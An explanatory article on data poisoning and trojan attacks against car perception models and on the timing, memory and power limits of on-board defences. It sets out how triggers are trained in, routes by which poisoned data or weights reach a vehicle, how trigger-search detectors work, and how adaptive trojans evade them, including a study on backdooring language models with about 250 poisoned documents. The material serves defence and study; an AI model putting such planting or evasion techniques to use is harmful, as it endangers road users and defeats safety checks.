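# Defences against data poisoning and trojan attacks that are light enough to run in a car

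## What are data poisoning and trojan attacks, and how could they reach a car?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A trojan, which much of the literature calls a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Poisoning the training data is the best-known way to put a trojan into a model, but an attacker with access to the finished model can also change its parameters directly. Some poisoning produces no trojan and only makes the model worse.

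Data poisoning and trojan attacks are a worry for cars, which use learned models to recognise signs, lanes and pedestrians, because a wrong answer at speed can kill someone. Researchers have published many defences, but many of them need more computation than a car's computer can spare while driving. How much computation a defence needs therefore matters as much as how well it works.

### How a classifier learns, and what poisoning does to it

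A classifier is a function that takes an input, say a photograph of a road sign, and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is its answer. The function contains a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training starts from examples with known answers, called labels, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the scores disagree with the labels. Write F(x; θ) for the scores that a model with weights θ gives to an input x, y for the label and L for the loss. Training then looks for the weights that

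minimise Σ L(F(x; θ), y), summed over all training examples (x, y).

True and false labels enter this formula in the same way. Anyone who controls some of the pairs (x, y) controls part of the sum, and the optimisation fits those pairs just as it fits the rest. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled images not used in training.

The crudest kind of poisoning lowers a network's overall accuracy. Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of sign photographs in 43 classes. (A widely used version has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images.) They added faint patterns to the training images, computed so that the network could reach a low loss without learning what the signs look like. Accuracy on ordinary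 images fell from 99.90% to 10.6% when they poisoned every training image at the strongest of three settings, which made the patterns slightly visible. When 5% of the images stayed clean, accuracy remained above 90%.

An attacker with that much control would also get caught, because a model that fails on nine signs out of ten would fail its first test. In their review *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) say that a model this damaged is unlikely to reach production.

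An attacker can also poison the data so that the model misclassifies only particular inputs, with no trigger needed. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) cites an experiment on collaborative training in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data caused the misclassification of one target class with a 99% success rate. A test set with enough examples of that class will expose the attack. It's much less likely to expose an attack on one particular sign at one junction, because it may well contain no picture of that sign.

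A trojan adds a condition. The poisoned examples carry the trigger, and their label is the target class, the wrong answer that the attacker wants. Let T(x) be the image x with the trigger added and t the target class. Training on the mixture means finding the weights that

minimise Σ L(F(x; θ), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(F(T(x); θ), t) over the poisoned ones.

The first sum keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs, and the second trains it to predict the target class when the trigger is present. The two goals conflict very little because a large network has enough capacity to fit both.

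### The BadNets experiment

*BadNets*, a paper from New York University, described the first trojan attack to become widely known. The researchers trained a detector on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, grouped as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With these triggers present, the detector classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, respectively. Its average accuracy on signs without a trigger was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the attack.

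Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. However, one photograph is limited evidence that the attack works on the road, and the detector had only three classes, far fewer than 43. The averages also hide a weakness in the attack. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a developer who checked each class separately might have questioned the drop.

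The researchers found groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer (the last layer that extracts visual features) that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. Several later defences look for traces like these.

A trojan differs from an adversarial sticker, which also makes a model misclassify a sign but works on a model that nobody has tampered with. To make the sticker, the attacker computes a pattern that exploits weaknesses the model already has, and must use whatever pattern the computation yields. With a trojan, the attacker chooses the trigger first and trains the model to respond to it, so the trigger can be something inconspicuous.

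### Why an ordinary test misses a trojan

The running example is a classifier trained on GTSRB that labels a stop sign as an 80 km/h limit whenever the sign has a small yellow sticker on it. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the carmaker has a test set of 10,000 photographs, none with a sticker. A classifier trained without an attack gets 9,900 right, so its *clean accuracy*, the share of ordinary inputs classified correctly, is 99.0%. The trojaned classifier gets 9,880 right, or 98.8%. Two attack-free training runs with different random starting weights could easily differ by as much, so the carmaker accepts the trojaned model.

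Now take 500 photographs of stop signs with the sticker. The trojaned classifier labels 480 of them as 80 km/h limits. The *attack success rate*, the share of inputs with a trigger for which the model gives the attacker's answer, is 96%. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, puts the rate for successful targeted attacks at frequently over 90%, so the invented figure is nothing unusual. (Careful experimenters leave out images that truly belong to the target class, since those would count as hits without any attack.)

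The test did not reveal this because it contained no stickers. Even if ten stop signs with stickers had been included by chance and the classifier had got all ten wrong, clean accuracy would have fallen by a tenth of a percentage point. Testing signs with the sticker would expose the trojan at once, but the tester would have to know about the sticker.

A third measure, *recovered accuracy*, is the share of inputs with a trigger that receive their true label once a defence is applied. Suppose that, with a defence running, the car reads 300 of the 500 stickered signs correctly as stop signs, 50 as 80 km/h and 150 as something else, such as a yield sign. The attack success rate has fallen from 96% to 10%, but recovered accuracy is only 60%, so the car still misreads two in five of these signs. A study that reports only the attack success rate can therefore make a defence look much better than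 it would be on the road.

### Which parts of a car learn from data

Sign recognition is one of many learned functions in a car. Fernández Llorca and colleagues divide an automated vehicle's software into layers and judge that AI is predominant in localisation (placing the car on a map), perception, planning and interaction with people. They include predicting what other road users will do in perception. They judge that AI plays a smaller part in control (steering, acceleration and braking). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also lists infotainment and interior monitoring as uses of AI.

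An attack could also target network intrusion detection, in which a model checks the messages passing through a car's network and flags abnormal ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, uses intrusion detection in general as its example. Poisoned training data could teach the detector to ignore any traffic that carries the attacker's trigger. In a car, this would disable a component meant to catch other attacks.

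Researchers have demonstrated trojans for several driving functions, including lane and object detection. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes a trojan in a world model, a network that predicts how the scene ahead will develop. The trojan corrupts the prediction that the planning software acts on, so the car can make the wrong move even when the camera's view of the present is correct.

### How an attack could get in, and what the defender can see

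The defences a carmaker can use depend on what it has access to. If it has the training data, it can search that data for poisoned examples. If it has only the model's weights, it can still inspect the model. If it has only the model's outputs, it can do little except feed in images and look at the outputs.

| Route | Training data | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the carmaker collects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
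| Labels from contractors | Yes, with the labels | Yes | Yes |
| Purchased model, weights included | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Purchased sealed unit | No | No | Yes |
| Update, checked inside the car | No | Yes, if the car's software can read the model file | Yes |
| Fleet learning, where cars send weight changes | No | Yes, with each car's changes | Yes |

In principle, defenders can inspect the most when they have the collected data, but its volume and number of sources make it hard to check. Hapuarachchi and colleagues note that developers may gather sign images from untrusted places such as the internet. Hershkovitz describes how researchers showed in 2023 that they could poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset for about 60 US dollars, because the dataset pointed to web domains that had since lapsed.

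Whether such a small share is enough depends on the attack. A joint study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a trojan in a language model. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the data. That result is about text and may not carry over to road images, but if it does, a bigger fleet dataset would not protect against poisoning.

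A carmaker that uses labelling contractors can pay a second person to relabel a sample of their work. Hershkovitz warns that malicious workers are hard to spot when they scatter false labels among accurate ones, and suggests that 3% to 5% of annotators acting together could alter a model's behaviour. He bases this figure partly on data about careless answers from online survey workers, so it is a rough guess for professional labellers. Relabelling doesn't catch "clean-label" poisoning, in which the altered examples carry labels that look right to a person.

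Gu and colleagues worried most about purchased models. In their scenario, a customer specifies the network, an outside firm trains it, and the customer accepts the weights if accuracy on a private test set is high enough. The supplier may have poisoned the training data, or it may have set weights by hand, which leaves no poisoned examples to find. Reese and colleagues directed their programme at finished models because organisations that buy or download a model often can't see the data it was trained on.

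Further training by the buyer doesn't reliably remove a trojan either. In a second *BadNets* experiment, the researchers retrained the final layers of their trojaned US sign detector on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained detector scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a detector that had never contained the trojan scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Retraining had weakened the trojan considerably but hadn't removed it. A carmaker that buys a finished camera unit may be worse off if the supplier treats the weights as a trade secret. Fernández Llorca and colleagues want independent auditors to have confidential access to the model's internals.

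An update replaces the model's weights in cars that have already passed their tests. A digital signature lets the car's software confirm who sent the file, but not how the sender trained the model. The systems behind updates are also exposed to attack. VicOne, a firm that sells automotive security, describes back-end platforms as the control plane for vehicle functions and services. In principle, an intruder in such a platform could install the same trojan across a whole fleet at once.

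Fleet learning comes in two forms. In one, the cars upload recordings and the carmaker trains on them, so poisoned data can get in the same way as with any other collected data. In the other, federated learning, each car trains on its own recordings and sends back only changes to the weights, which a central server combines. This protects drivers' privacy, but Hershkovitz points out that it also prevents the server's operator from looking at the data behind a malicious contribution.

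### Has anyone done this to a real car?

Fernández Llorca and colleagues rank attacks on a four-level scale. At level I, researchers have shown the attack on a type of model that cars use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection. At level II, they have shown it on a driving task, and at level III, on a vehicle or testbed under safe conditions. Level IV means that a case has been reported on the road. Of the six entries in the table of poisoning and trojan studies, five are at level II, and the sixth, a trojan in lane detection, reached level III on a small testbed vehicle. Fernández Llorca and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither the media nor earlier research had reported any poisoning incident.

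As of October 2026 that still appears to be true for vehicles. Poisoning itself has happened elsewhere. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay fed it abuse until it produced racist messages, within 16 hours of its launch. Tay is one of four "real-world" cases that Hershkovitz presents, but none involves a vehicle and two are research demonstrations.

TechTime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026) reports that Upstream Security, a vendor, counted 494 automotive cyber incidents in 2025. Ransomware accounted for 44% of them and 68% involved data breaches, with some evidently counted under both. The article describes these more familiar kinds of incident and mentions model poisoning as a new risk. VicOne counted 610 incidents, which suggests that such totals depend heavily on what each source includes.

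News stories can also make laboratory studies sound like real attacks. The headline of El Periódico Mediterráneo's *Vehículos autónomos* (2026) was about criminals taking control of self-driving systems, but the article was based on a laboratory study of a trojan confined to one subnetwork of a larger model. Vectra AI, a vendor with little reason to play down the danger, gives no incidence figure in *Data poisoning* because it found none in any analyst or survey source it checked. The page does report that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. So attackers can use the purchased-model route, though malware packaged with a model is different from a trojan in its weights.

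The absence of recorded attacks should reassure a carmaker somewhat, but less than an absence of recorded car thefts would. A trojan has no visible effect on the road until someone displays its trigger, and when it does fire, the car misclassifies a sign, which also happens without an attacker. Crash investigators would struggle to tell the two apart; Fernández Llorca and colleagues mention their lack of training in automated systems and the secrecy of the designs. Even finding a trigger in the model might not prove that someone attacked it. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural trojans", exploitable shortcuts learned from honest data, such as an association between cows and grass.

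Another, simpler explanation for the lack of reported attacks is that attackers have had easier options. VicOne observes that they consistently chose the methods with the most impact for the least cost, and so far those have been attacks through office computers and back-end servers.

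## How much time, memory and power can a defence use in a car?

A defence that runs while the car is moving shares a computer with the software that drives the car. It can use only the computing time, memory and power that the driving software doesn't need, and it must not delay a braking command so long that the command comes too late. Checks made during training or before installation avoid both limits because they can run for hours on a server.

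### From camera frame to braking command

In the running example of the trojaned sign classifier, the camera captures an image of the stop sign and sends it to the driving computer, where perception software finds, crops and classifies the sign. Fusion software combines the result with lidar and radar data. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into a braking command, which travels to the brakes over the car's internal network.

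In *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026) timed most of this chain on a production driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility. Its cameras deliver a frame every 33 ms, while the main software chain runs on a 100 ms cycle. The time from exposure to the planner's output averaged 296 ms, with a standard deviation of 15 ms, against a budget of 350 ms. That leaves 54 ms on average, but only 9 ms for a frame three standard deviations slower than average. The engineers measured this in controlled scenarios and warn that times could vary more in busier scenes.

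The camera and the car's mechanical parts also add delay. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) attributes about 120 ms of a roughly 500 ms delay in a remotely driven test vehicle to the camera, and an estimated 270 ms to the steering. The delay for brakes may be different.

*SWIFT* (2026) describes a test in simulation that delayed each driving command. The car completed 52% of its routes successfully with a delay of 100 ms, and fewer than 1% with 1,000 ms. Its driving score was 76 at 100 ms and 50 at 500 ms. Longer delays also made decisions less frequent, because the planner waited for each command to take effect before making the next one, so the test doesn't show how much of the harm came from lateness alone.

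How much of a defence's running time adds to the delay depends on where the defence sits in the processing chain. Input purification has to finish before the classifier can start, so all of its running time adds to the delay. An input check can run in parallel with the classifier, and it delays the command only if the planner waits for its result. A check that uses the classifier's internal features has to wait for them but doesn't need to compute them again.

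A defence may have more time to check signs than pedestrians. In the Sony Honda computer, sign recognition runs on a second chip, outside the main processing chain, and the fusion software corrects the sign results for movement since the camera took the image. A slow check on a sign therefore needn't delay obstacle detection.

### What fits into 33 milliseconds

Suppose the camera delivers 30 frames a second, or one every 33.3 ms. Perception consists of a single forward pass that takes 20 ms, which leaves 13.3 ms before the next frame. The table shows what happens if one processor does all the work and the planner waits for the defence.

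| Defence | Time per frame | Most frames per second | Distance travelled at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 ms | 50 | 0.6 m |
| 10% of a forward pass | 22 ms | 45 | 0.6 m |
| One extra pass | 40 ms | 25 | 1.1 m |
| Ten extra passes | 220 ms | 4.5 | 6.1 m |

Even the lightest defence, one extra pass, can overload the processor. The pass delays each result by only 20 ms, or about half a metre of driving, but it raises the processing time to 40 ms per frame, and a new frame arrives every 33.3 ms. If the processor queues every frame, the backlog grows, and a frame that arrives after ten seconds waits two seconds before processing starts.

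It's better to drop frames. *IndoorBEV* (2026) describes a perception system for indoor robots whose queue keeps only the latest data. With such a queue, the car in the worked example would lose five of every 30 frames. *ADPerf* (2025) reports that obstacle detection in Autoware, an open-source driving system, also dropped 6.8% of lidar frames in simulation, where it averaged 128 ms per frame.

In the example, a second processor would restore throughput, the number of frames processed per second, because it could check one frame while the first processor classified the next. It would not reduce latency, the delay before a result is ready, which would still be 40 ms for a checked result. Ten extra passes, run one after another, would keep six more processors fully busy, and the result would still take 220 ms. Running the ten passes together as a batch can be much faster, but only if the chip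 has idle arithmetic units.

A carmaker could also check fewer frames. One extra pass on every second frame brings the work to 60 ms per two frames, which just fits in the 66.7 ms available. The ten-pass check could be spread over 15 successive frames, using the 13.3 ms left over in each. It would then take half a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres. That may be soon enough for a distant sign, but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

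A pass through a small model also takes much less time than a pass through the whole perception system. If classifying one cropped sign takes 0.5 ms, ten extra passes take 5 ms per sign. The spare time covers two signs in a frame, but three signs need 15 ms and miss the deadline.

### Why the average is not enough

A defence that is fast enough on average is still unacceptable if it meets its deadline with one sign in view but misses it with three. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in object detectors, which take longer to remove duplicate detections when there are more candidates. Attackers can exploit this with images that produce many false candidates. A defence whose running time depends on the image would give them another way to slow the car's processing.

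Worst-case latency is also hard to establish. The survey reserves the term for a proven or exhaustively tested maximum, and most of the studies it covers only searched for slow inputs. Rare delays are hard to predict from typical times. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports a median of 59.5 ms from image to motor command in a model car, with a tail reaching 308 ms. The neural network took only 2.5 ms of the median, and most of the delay came from reading out the camera and sending images over Wi-Fi.

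A small overrun can cause a longer delay later in the software. In an earlier version of the Sony Honda system, the fusion software waited for all its inputs on a fixed 100 ms cycle. Saito and colleagues found that its worst-case latency was the normal latency plus one full cycle. In such a design, a defence that adds 2 ms could make a result miss its slot and arrive 100 ms late. Their new design removes this wait, but they give no proven upper bound on its latency.

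Speeding up a car's other software can free time for a defence. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports that changing the order of tasks cut the worst observed latency in a simulated Autoware benchmark by 63%, to under 25 ms. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that faster data transfer between software modules would save about 232 ms on average on a full-size vehicle with seven cameras, though part of that figure is an estimate. Both savings are far larger than the time one extra pass takes in the example.

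### Why memory and heat can be the limit

A chip has to fetch a model's weights and inputs from memory before it can compute with them. If it does both at once, each step takes roughly

time = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second).

*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) applies this formula to one large model on two Nvidia products, the Jetson AGX Thor (a module for robots and vehicles) and the RTX 5090 desktop card. The Thor is rated at 250 trillion operations a second and the card at 210, but the calculated minimum time is 340 ms on the Thor and 108 ms on the card. The Thor is slower because its memory delivers 273 gigabytes a second, compared with 1,792 for the card. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) also finds that memory limits even the image-processing part of a robot model on the Thor, whereas arithmetic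 limits it on most other chips.

Some defences would reach this limit early. Suppose an input check compares each image's 2,048 internal features with those of 10,000 clean reference images, stored at four bytes per feature. It has to read 82 megabytes per check. At the speeds that *Pagoda* (2025) reports for the older Jetson AGX Orin, the reading takes about 0.5 ms and the arithmetic about 0.004 ms. Quantising the features to one byte each would cut the reading time to about 0.12 ms. Either version would fit into 13.3 ms, but the driving model often uses the same memory, so a defence can slow it down even when the two run on separate processors.

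Heat also limits how much power a defence can use. A car can easily supply another 50 watts, but the computer has to get rid of them as heat, sometimes in a closed housing on a hot day. A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed, which slows both the defence and the driving model. A one-minute test on a cool laboratory bench can miss this slowdown.

### What the hardware offers

Cars run learned functions on three broad classes of hardware. The central driving computer runs perception and planning. A smart camera or a domain controller, which manages one group of functions such as parking, handles a narrower task. Microcontrollers operate individual parts such as brakes and door locks.

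| Hardware | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Central computer: Jetson AGX Thor | 250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, peak | 273 GB/s, peak |
| Central computer: Jetson AGX Orin | 42 trillion 32-bit operations per second, peak; 14.7 trillion measured | 64 GB; 205 GB/s peak, 164 GB/s measured |
| Smart camera or domain controller | About 16 trillion 8-bit operations per second, estimated need | Varies by supplier |
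| Microcontroller: Infineon TC397 | Six cores at 300 MHz | 16 MB for programs, 2.5 MB of working memory |
| Microcontroller: Infineon TC224 | One core at 133 MHz | 1 MB for programs, 96 KB of working memory |

The Thor is rated at 130 watts, and *EdgeReasoning* (2025) gives the Orin a configurable range of 15 to 60 watts. Microcontrollers need far less. The two Jetsons are general-purpose modules that researchers install in test vehicles, so they are only a guide to what production cars contain.

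Peak figures greatly overstate what a defence can use. *Pagoda* reports that the Orin reached about a third of its theoretical arithmetic speed. A defence can use only what the driving software leaves of that third. In the Sony Honda computer, each of the two main chips has 24 GB of memory and runs more than 50 software components.

Newer driving models leave even less time for a defence. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) presents a method for speeding up such models, but two of them still took 0.87 and 3.7 seconds per decision on an Orin in a vehicle. A defence that needs one extra pass through the faster model would add most of a second. Laboratory timings can understate the delay. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model that met a 1.2-second deadline on median inference time but took 1.5 seconds from camera exposure to finished plan.

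The smart-camera figure in the table is an estimate of how much computing the camera needs, not a chip's rating. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (Parsa, Han and Choi, 2026) estimates that the early vision stages of a compact driving model need 16 trillion operations per second and the whole model needs 85 trillion. A supplier has little reason to pay for a chip with much more capacity than the camera's own task requires. If the camera is a sealed unit, the carmaker also needs the supplier's help to add anything to it.

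### Milliseconds become microseconds on the internal network

Most control units in a car exchange messages over the Controller Area Network, or CAN. Modern vehicles have 70 to 100 such units, according to *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Classic CAN carries at most 1 megabit a second, the newer CAN FD 8 megabits and automotive Ethernet 10 gigabits. A classic CAN message holds at most eight bytes of data, which is enough for a braking command. An uncompressed high-definition image would take about 50 seconds to send over classic CAN, so cameras need a faster link.

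Sending a command over CAN adds little to the time needed to process a frame and act on it. Parsa and colleagues allow 3 ms for final safety checks, path adjustments and the CAN command together. A model that inspects CAN traffic for intrusions, which could itself be the target of a trojan, has much less time. In *Android Head Units vs. in-Vehicle ECUs*, Andreica, Curiac and colleagues recorded gaps of about 200 microseconds between messages in three vehicle systems. In the worst case, the gap on a 500 kbit/s network can shrink to 6 microseconds. A detector that stores messages as they arrive has somewhat longer, because it can process one message while the next arrives, and an eight-byte message takes over 200 microseconds to transmit at that speed.

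Andreica and colleagues ran several intrusion detectors on real microcontrollers. On the TC224, a decision tree needed about 1 microsecond per message and a random forest, which combines many trees, needed up to 11.6 microseconds. Ten extra passes through that forest would fit into a typical gap between messages. AdaBoost, another detector, took 5.3 milliseconds on the same chip, which is too slow even without a defence. On an old 50 MHz chip, even the decision tree took 4.3 milliseconds.

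Memory can run out first. The random forest for driver-assistance traffic filled 476 KB of the TC224's 1 MB, so a defence that kept a second forest for comparison would bring the total above 90%. Better chips can run small neural networks. The network in *Lightweight Deep Learning for Cyber-Resilient Heavy Vehicles* (Bar-on, Shirazi and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs a truck's internal signals, takes up less than 1 MB after quantisation. The TC397 could store several models of that size.

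### Could the cloud do the work instead?

*Managing Bandwidth* (2024) argues for sending some driving computation to remote servers. The servers' chips are so much faster than a car's that they can make up for the time lost in transmission, and the car can keep a smaller model as a fallback. This could make it practical for a defence to run ten extra passes.

The connection makes it difficult to run a defence on a remote server. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, measured a round trip of 36.6 ms between their test vehicle in Minneapolis and a server in the same area. That is longer than the gap between two frames, and the server's computing time would add to it. Switching between cell towers increased the delay of a frame by up to 85%.

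Upload bandwidth is also limited. Six high-definition cameras at 30 frames a second produce about 9 gigabits of raw data a second, which Parsa and colleagues assume a car can compress to between 30 and 120 megabits a second. Fezeu and colleagues measured average upload speeds of 47 to 78 megabits a second while driving. Four compressed camera streams would fit at their rate of 8 megabits a second each, but adding a lidar raises the total to 309 megabits a second. *TURBO* (2025) reports that the delay from limited bandwidth cancels all the benefit of simple offloading.

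Compression discards fine detail, so a faint trojan trigger might fool the model in the car but be missing from the image that reaches the server. The car could instead send the model's internal features for the server to check. Parsa and colleagues estimate that sending such features takes 10 to 25 megabits a second.

Coverage also fails at times. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) reports intermittent gaps in 5G service during test drives in Modena, despite wide coverage in the area. If the car drives on as normal when no verdict arrives, an attacker can put the sticker on a sign where there is no signal, or jam the signal. Braking whenever a verdict is missing would make a lost connection a hazard. A car that depends on its defence for safety therefore needs a version that runs on board.

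The cloud is much better suited to work that can wait. If a car saved ten small pictures, 12 KB each, of every sign it passed, a thousand signs would take up about 120 MB. The car could upload that in under half a minute at the slowest of the average speeds in Minneapolis, or overnight over home Wi-Fi. The carmaker could then run checks that need a lot of computing, and look for road signs that one car classified differently from the rest of the fleet. Parsa and colleagues assume that private cars are parked for about 95% of the time, so the car's own computer could do some of this work while parked. A late discovery wouldn't protect the first car to encounter the sticker, but it could let the carmaker withdraw the model before other cars encounter it.

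## Why do existing detection methods need so much computation?

Existing detection methods need so much computation mainly to make up for information the defender lacks. An inspector who receives a finished model doesn't know what the trigger looks like and has to search for it. If a check can use only the model's outputs, one forward pass provides little information, so the check runs the model on many altered copies of the same image. To recover the true label of a sign with a sticker on it, a defence often has to reconstruct the part of the image under the sticker, and the networks that do this well are slow.

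### Searching for an unknown trigger

Trigger search is a form of model inspection that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished weights. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. For example, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, each black or white, has about 26 billion combinations of pattern and position in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and that count excludes coloured triggers such as a yellow sticker. At 0.5 ms per forward pass, the time assumed earlier for one cropped sign, testing all 26 billion on a single photograph would take five months.

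Gradients make the trigger search feasible. In training, the backward pass computes how to change the weights so that the loss falls. A trigger search keeps the weights fixed and uses the backward pass to compute how to change the image so that the model's output moves towards a chosen class.

The best-known method of this kind is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. The inspector needs the model's weights and a clean reference set, a small set of trusted images without triggers. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern p and a mask m. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the picture at that point. Stamping the candidate onto an image x gives

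x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p, multiplied pixel by pixel.

For a possible target class t, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask and pattern that

minimise Σ L(F(x′; θ), t) + λ · (sum of all mask values).

The first term is computed over the clean reference images and is small when the candidate makes the model classify all of them as class t. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, the search could paste a complete 80 km/h sign over every image.

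*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, a 2022 comparison of such defences, divides the procedure into three steps:

1. Choose a class and find the smallest trigger that turns images of all other classes into it. Each round of this search stamps the candidate onto a batch of images, runs a forward and a backward pass, and adjusts the mask and pattern slightly.
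2. Repeat the search for every class, which yields one mask per class.
3. Compare the sizes of the masks and look for one that is abnormally small.

A trojan gives the model a shortcut. Making a classifier read any road sign as an 80 km/h limit normally takes a large change to the picture, but a small sticker is enough when the classifier has a trojan.

To decide what counts as abnormally small, Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index for each class:

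anomaly index = |mask size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. If the median mask size is 90 pixels, the MAD is 12 and the mask for 80 km/h covers 18 pixels, then that mask's index is (90 − 18) ÷ (1.4826 × 12), or about 4. Neural Cleanse flags small masks with an index above 2, so it would flag this class.

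That threshold is rather low for a classifier with 43 classes. If the mask sizes of a clean model followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would lie more than two standard deviations below the median. With 43 classes, that is about one false alarm per clean model on average. A carmaker would have to raise the threshold or use more computation to examine each flagged class.

### From 43 searches to 1,806

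The cost of the search is roughly

classes × steps × images per step × (forward pass + backward pass).

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls this search the most time-consuming part of the defence and notes that the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of classes.

The running example assumes 1,000 steps per class and 32 images per step. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so each image takes as long as three forward passes. The 43 searches therefore take as long as 4.1 million forward passes, or 34 minutes at 0.5 ms per pass. If the inspector had to search through the whole perception system, at 20 ms per pass, the searches would take 23 hours.

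These figures rely on Neural Cleanse's assumption that the trigger works on every kind of sign. The trojan in the running example affects only stop signs, so a search for one small pattern that gets all other signs classified as an 80 km/h limit may find nothing unusual. The inspector would have to search each pair of source and target classes separately. With 43 classes there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 pairs, and searching them all would take 24 hours for the sign classifier and 40 days for the perception system.

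A car's computer is also poorly suited to this work. A backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the computer has to keep them in memory. Software for running models in a product often leaves out the backward pass. Quantisation also makes a model's output change in small jumps because of rounding, and the gradient is zero between the jumps. The inspector would normally search the original, higher-precision model on a server instead.

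Even a completed search can give the wrong answer. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. It can then miss even the simple patches it was designed to find. The search can also find a pattern that works almost perfectly for a class that nobody attacked. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. Restarting the search from several random patterns makes a bad local minimum less likely, but ten restarts take ten times as much computation.

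Large triggers are harder to find because of the penalty on mask size. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports this weakness. Many defenders use the reconstructed trigger to retrain the model to ignore the real one. The paper also points out that this retraining removes much less of the trojan if the two triggers differ.

The same review also describes a faster search method, STS, which looks for a pattern that makes the model's scores similar for all images, whichever class scores highest. It needs one search instead of 43, which would cut the time in the example from 34 minutes to 48 seconds.

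K-Arm, one of the methods that Reese and colleagues describe, still searches class by class but spends most of its steps on classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. Choosing too early would be risky because, although the target class had the smallest mask after the first round in one test model, its mask stayed larger than many others until the fifth round in another. K-Arm therefore picks classes partly at random, so that it can return to a class that looked unpromising. Its developers report that it takes 62% to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and ABS. ABS is a method that looks for individual neurons able to switch the model's answer. The same saving would cut the 34 minutes to between 20 seconds and 13 minutes.

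An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, can make any gradient search harder. The search works partly because trojaned models usually respond to rough copies of the trigger as well as to the exact one, so a nearly correct candidate lowers the loss, and the gradient then points towards a better one. A TrojAI team used a technique called GRASP to train trojans that respond less readily to rough copies, and reports that these trojans evaded gradient-based detection and remained effective.

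### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest test of model inspection was TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues directed. It began in 2020 and covered image classification, object detection, language, game-like control tasks and cybersecurity. The test teams, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), produced 19,264 models, about half of which contained trojans.

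Research teams developed detectors using models labelled as clean or trojaned, then submitted their software to NIST, which tested it on models the teams had never seen. The tests ran on virtual machines, each with one Nvidia V100 graphics card with 32 GB of memory, ten processor cores, 128 GB of main memory and no network connection. NIST later replaced the V100s with faster A100s. Even the original setup was a data-centre server with far more memory than the car computers described earlier.

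The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best trigger searches scored between 0.86 and 0.93 in the five image-classification rounds, and 0.96 and 0.93 in the two object-detection rounds. Reese and colleagues consider trigger search arguably the programme's most successful approach, particularly in later rounds with larger models.

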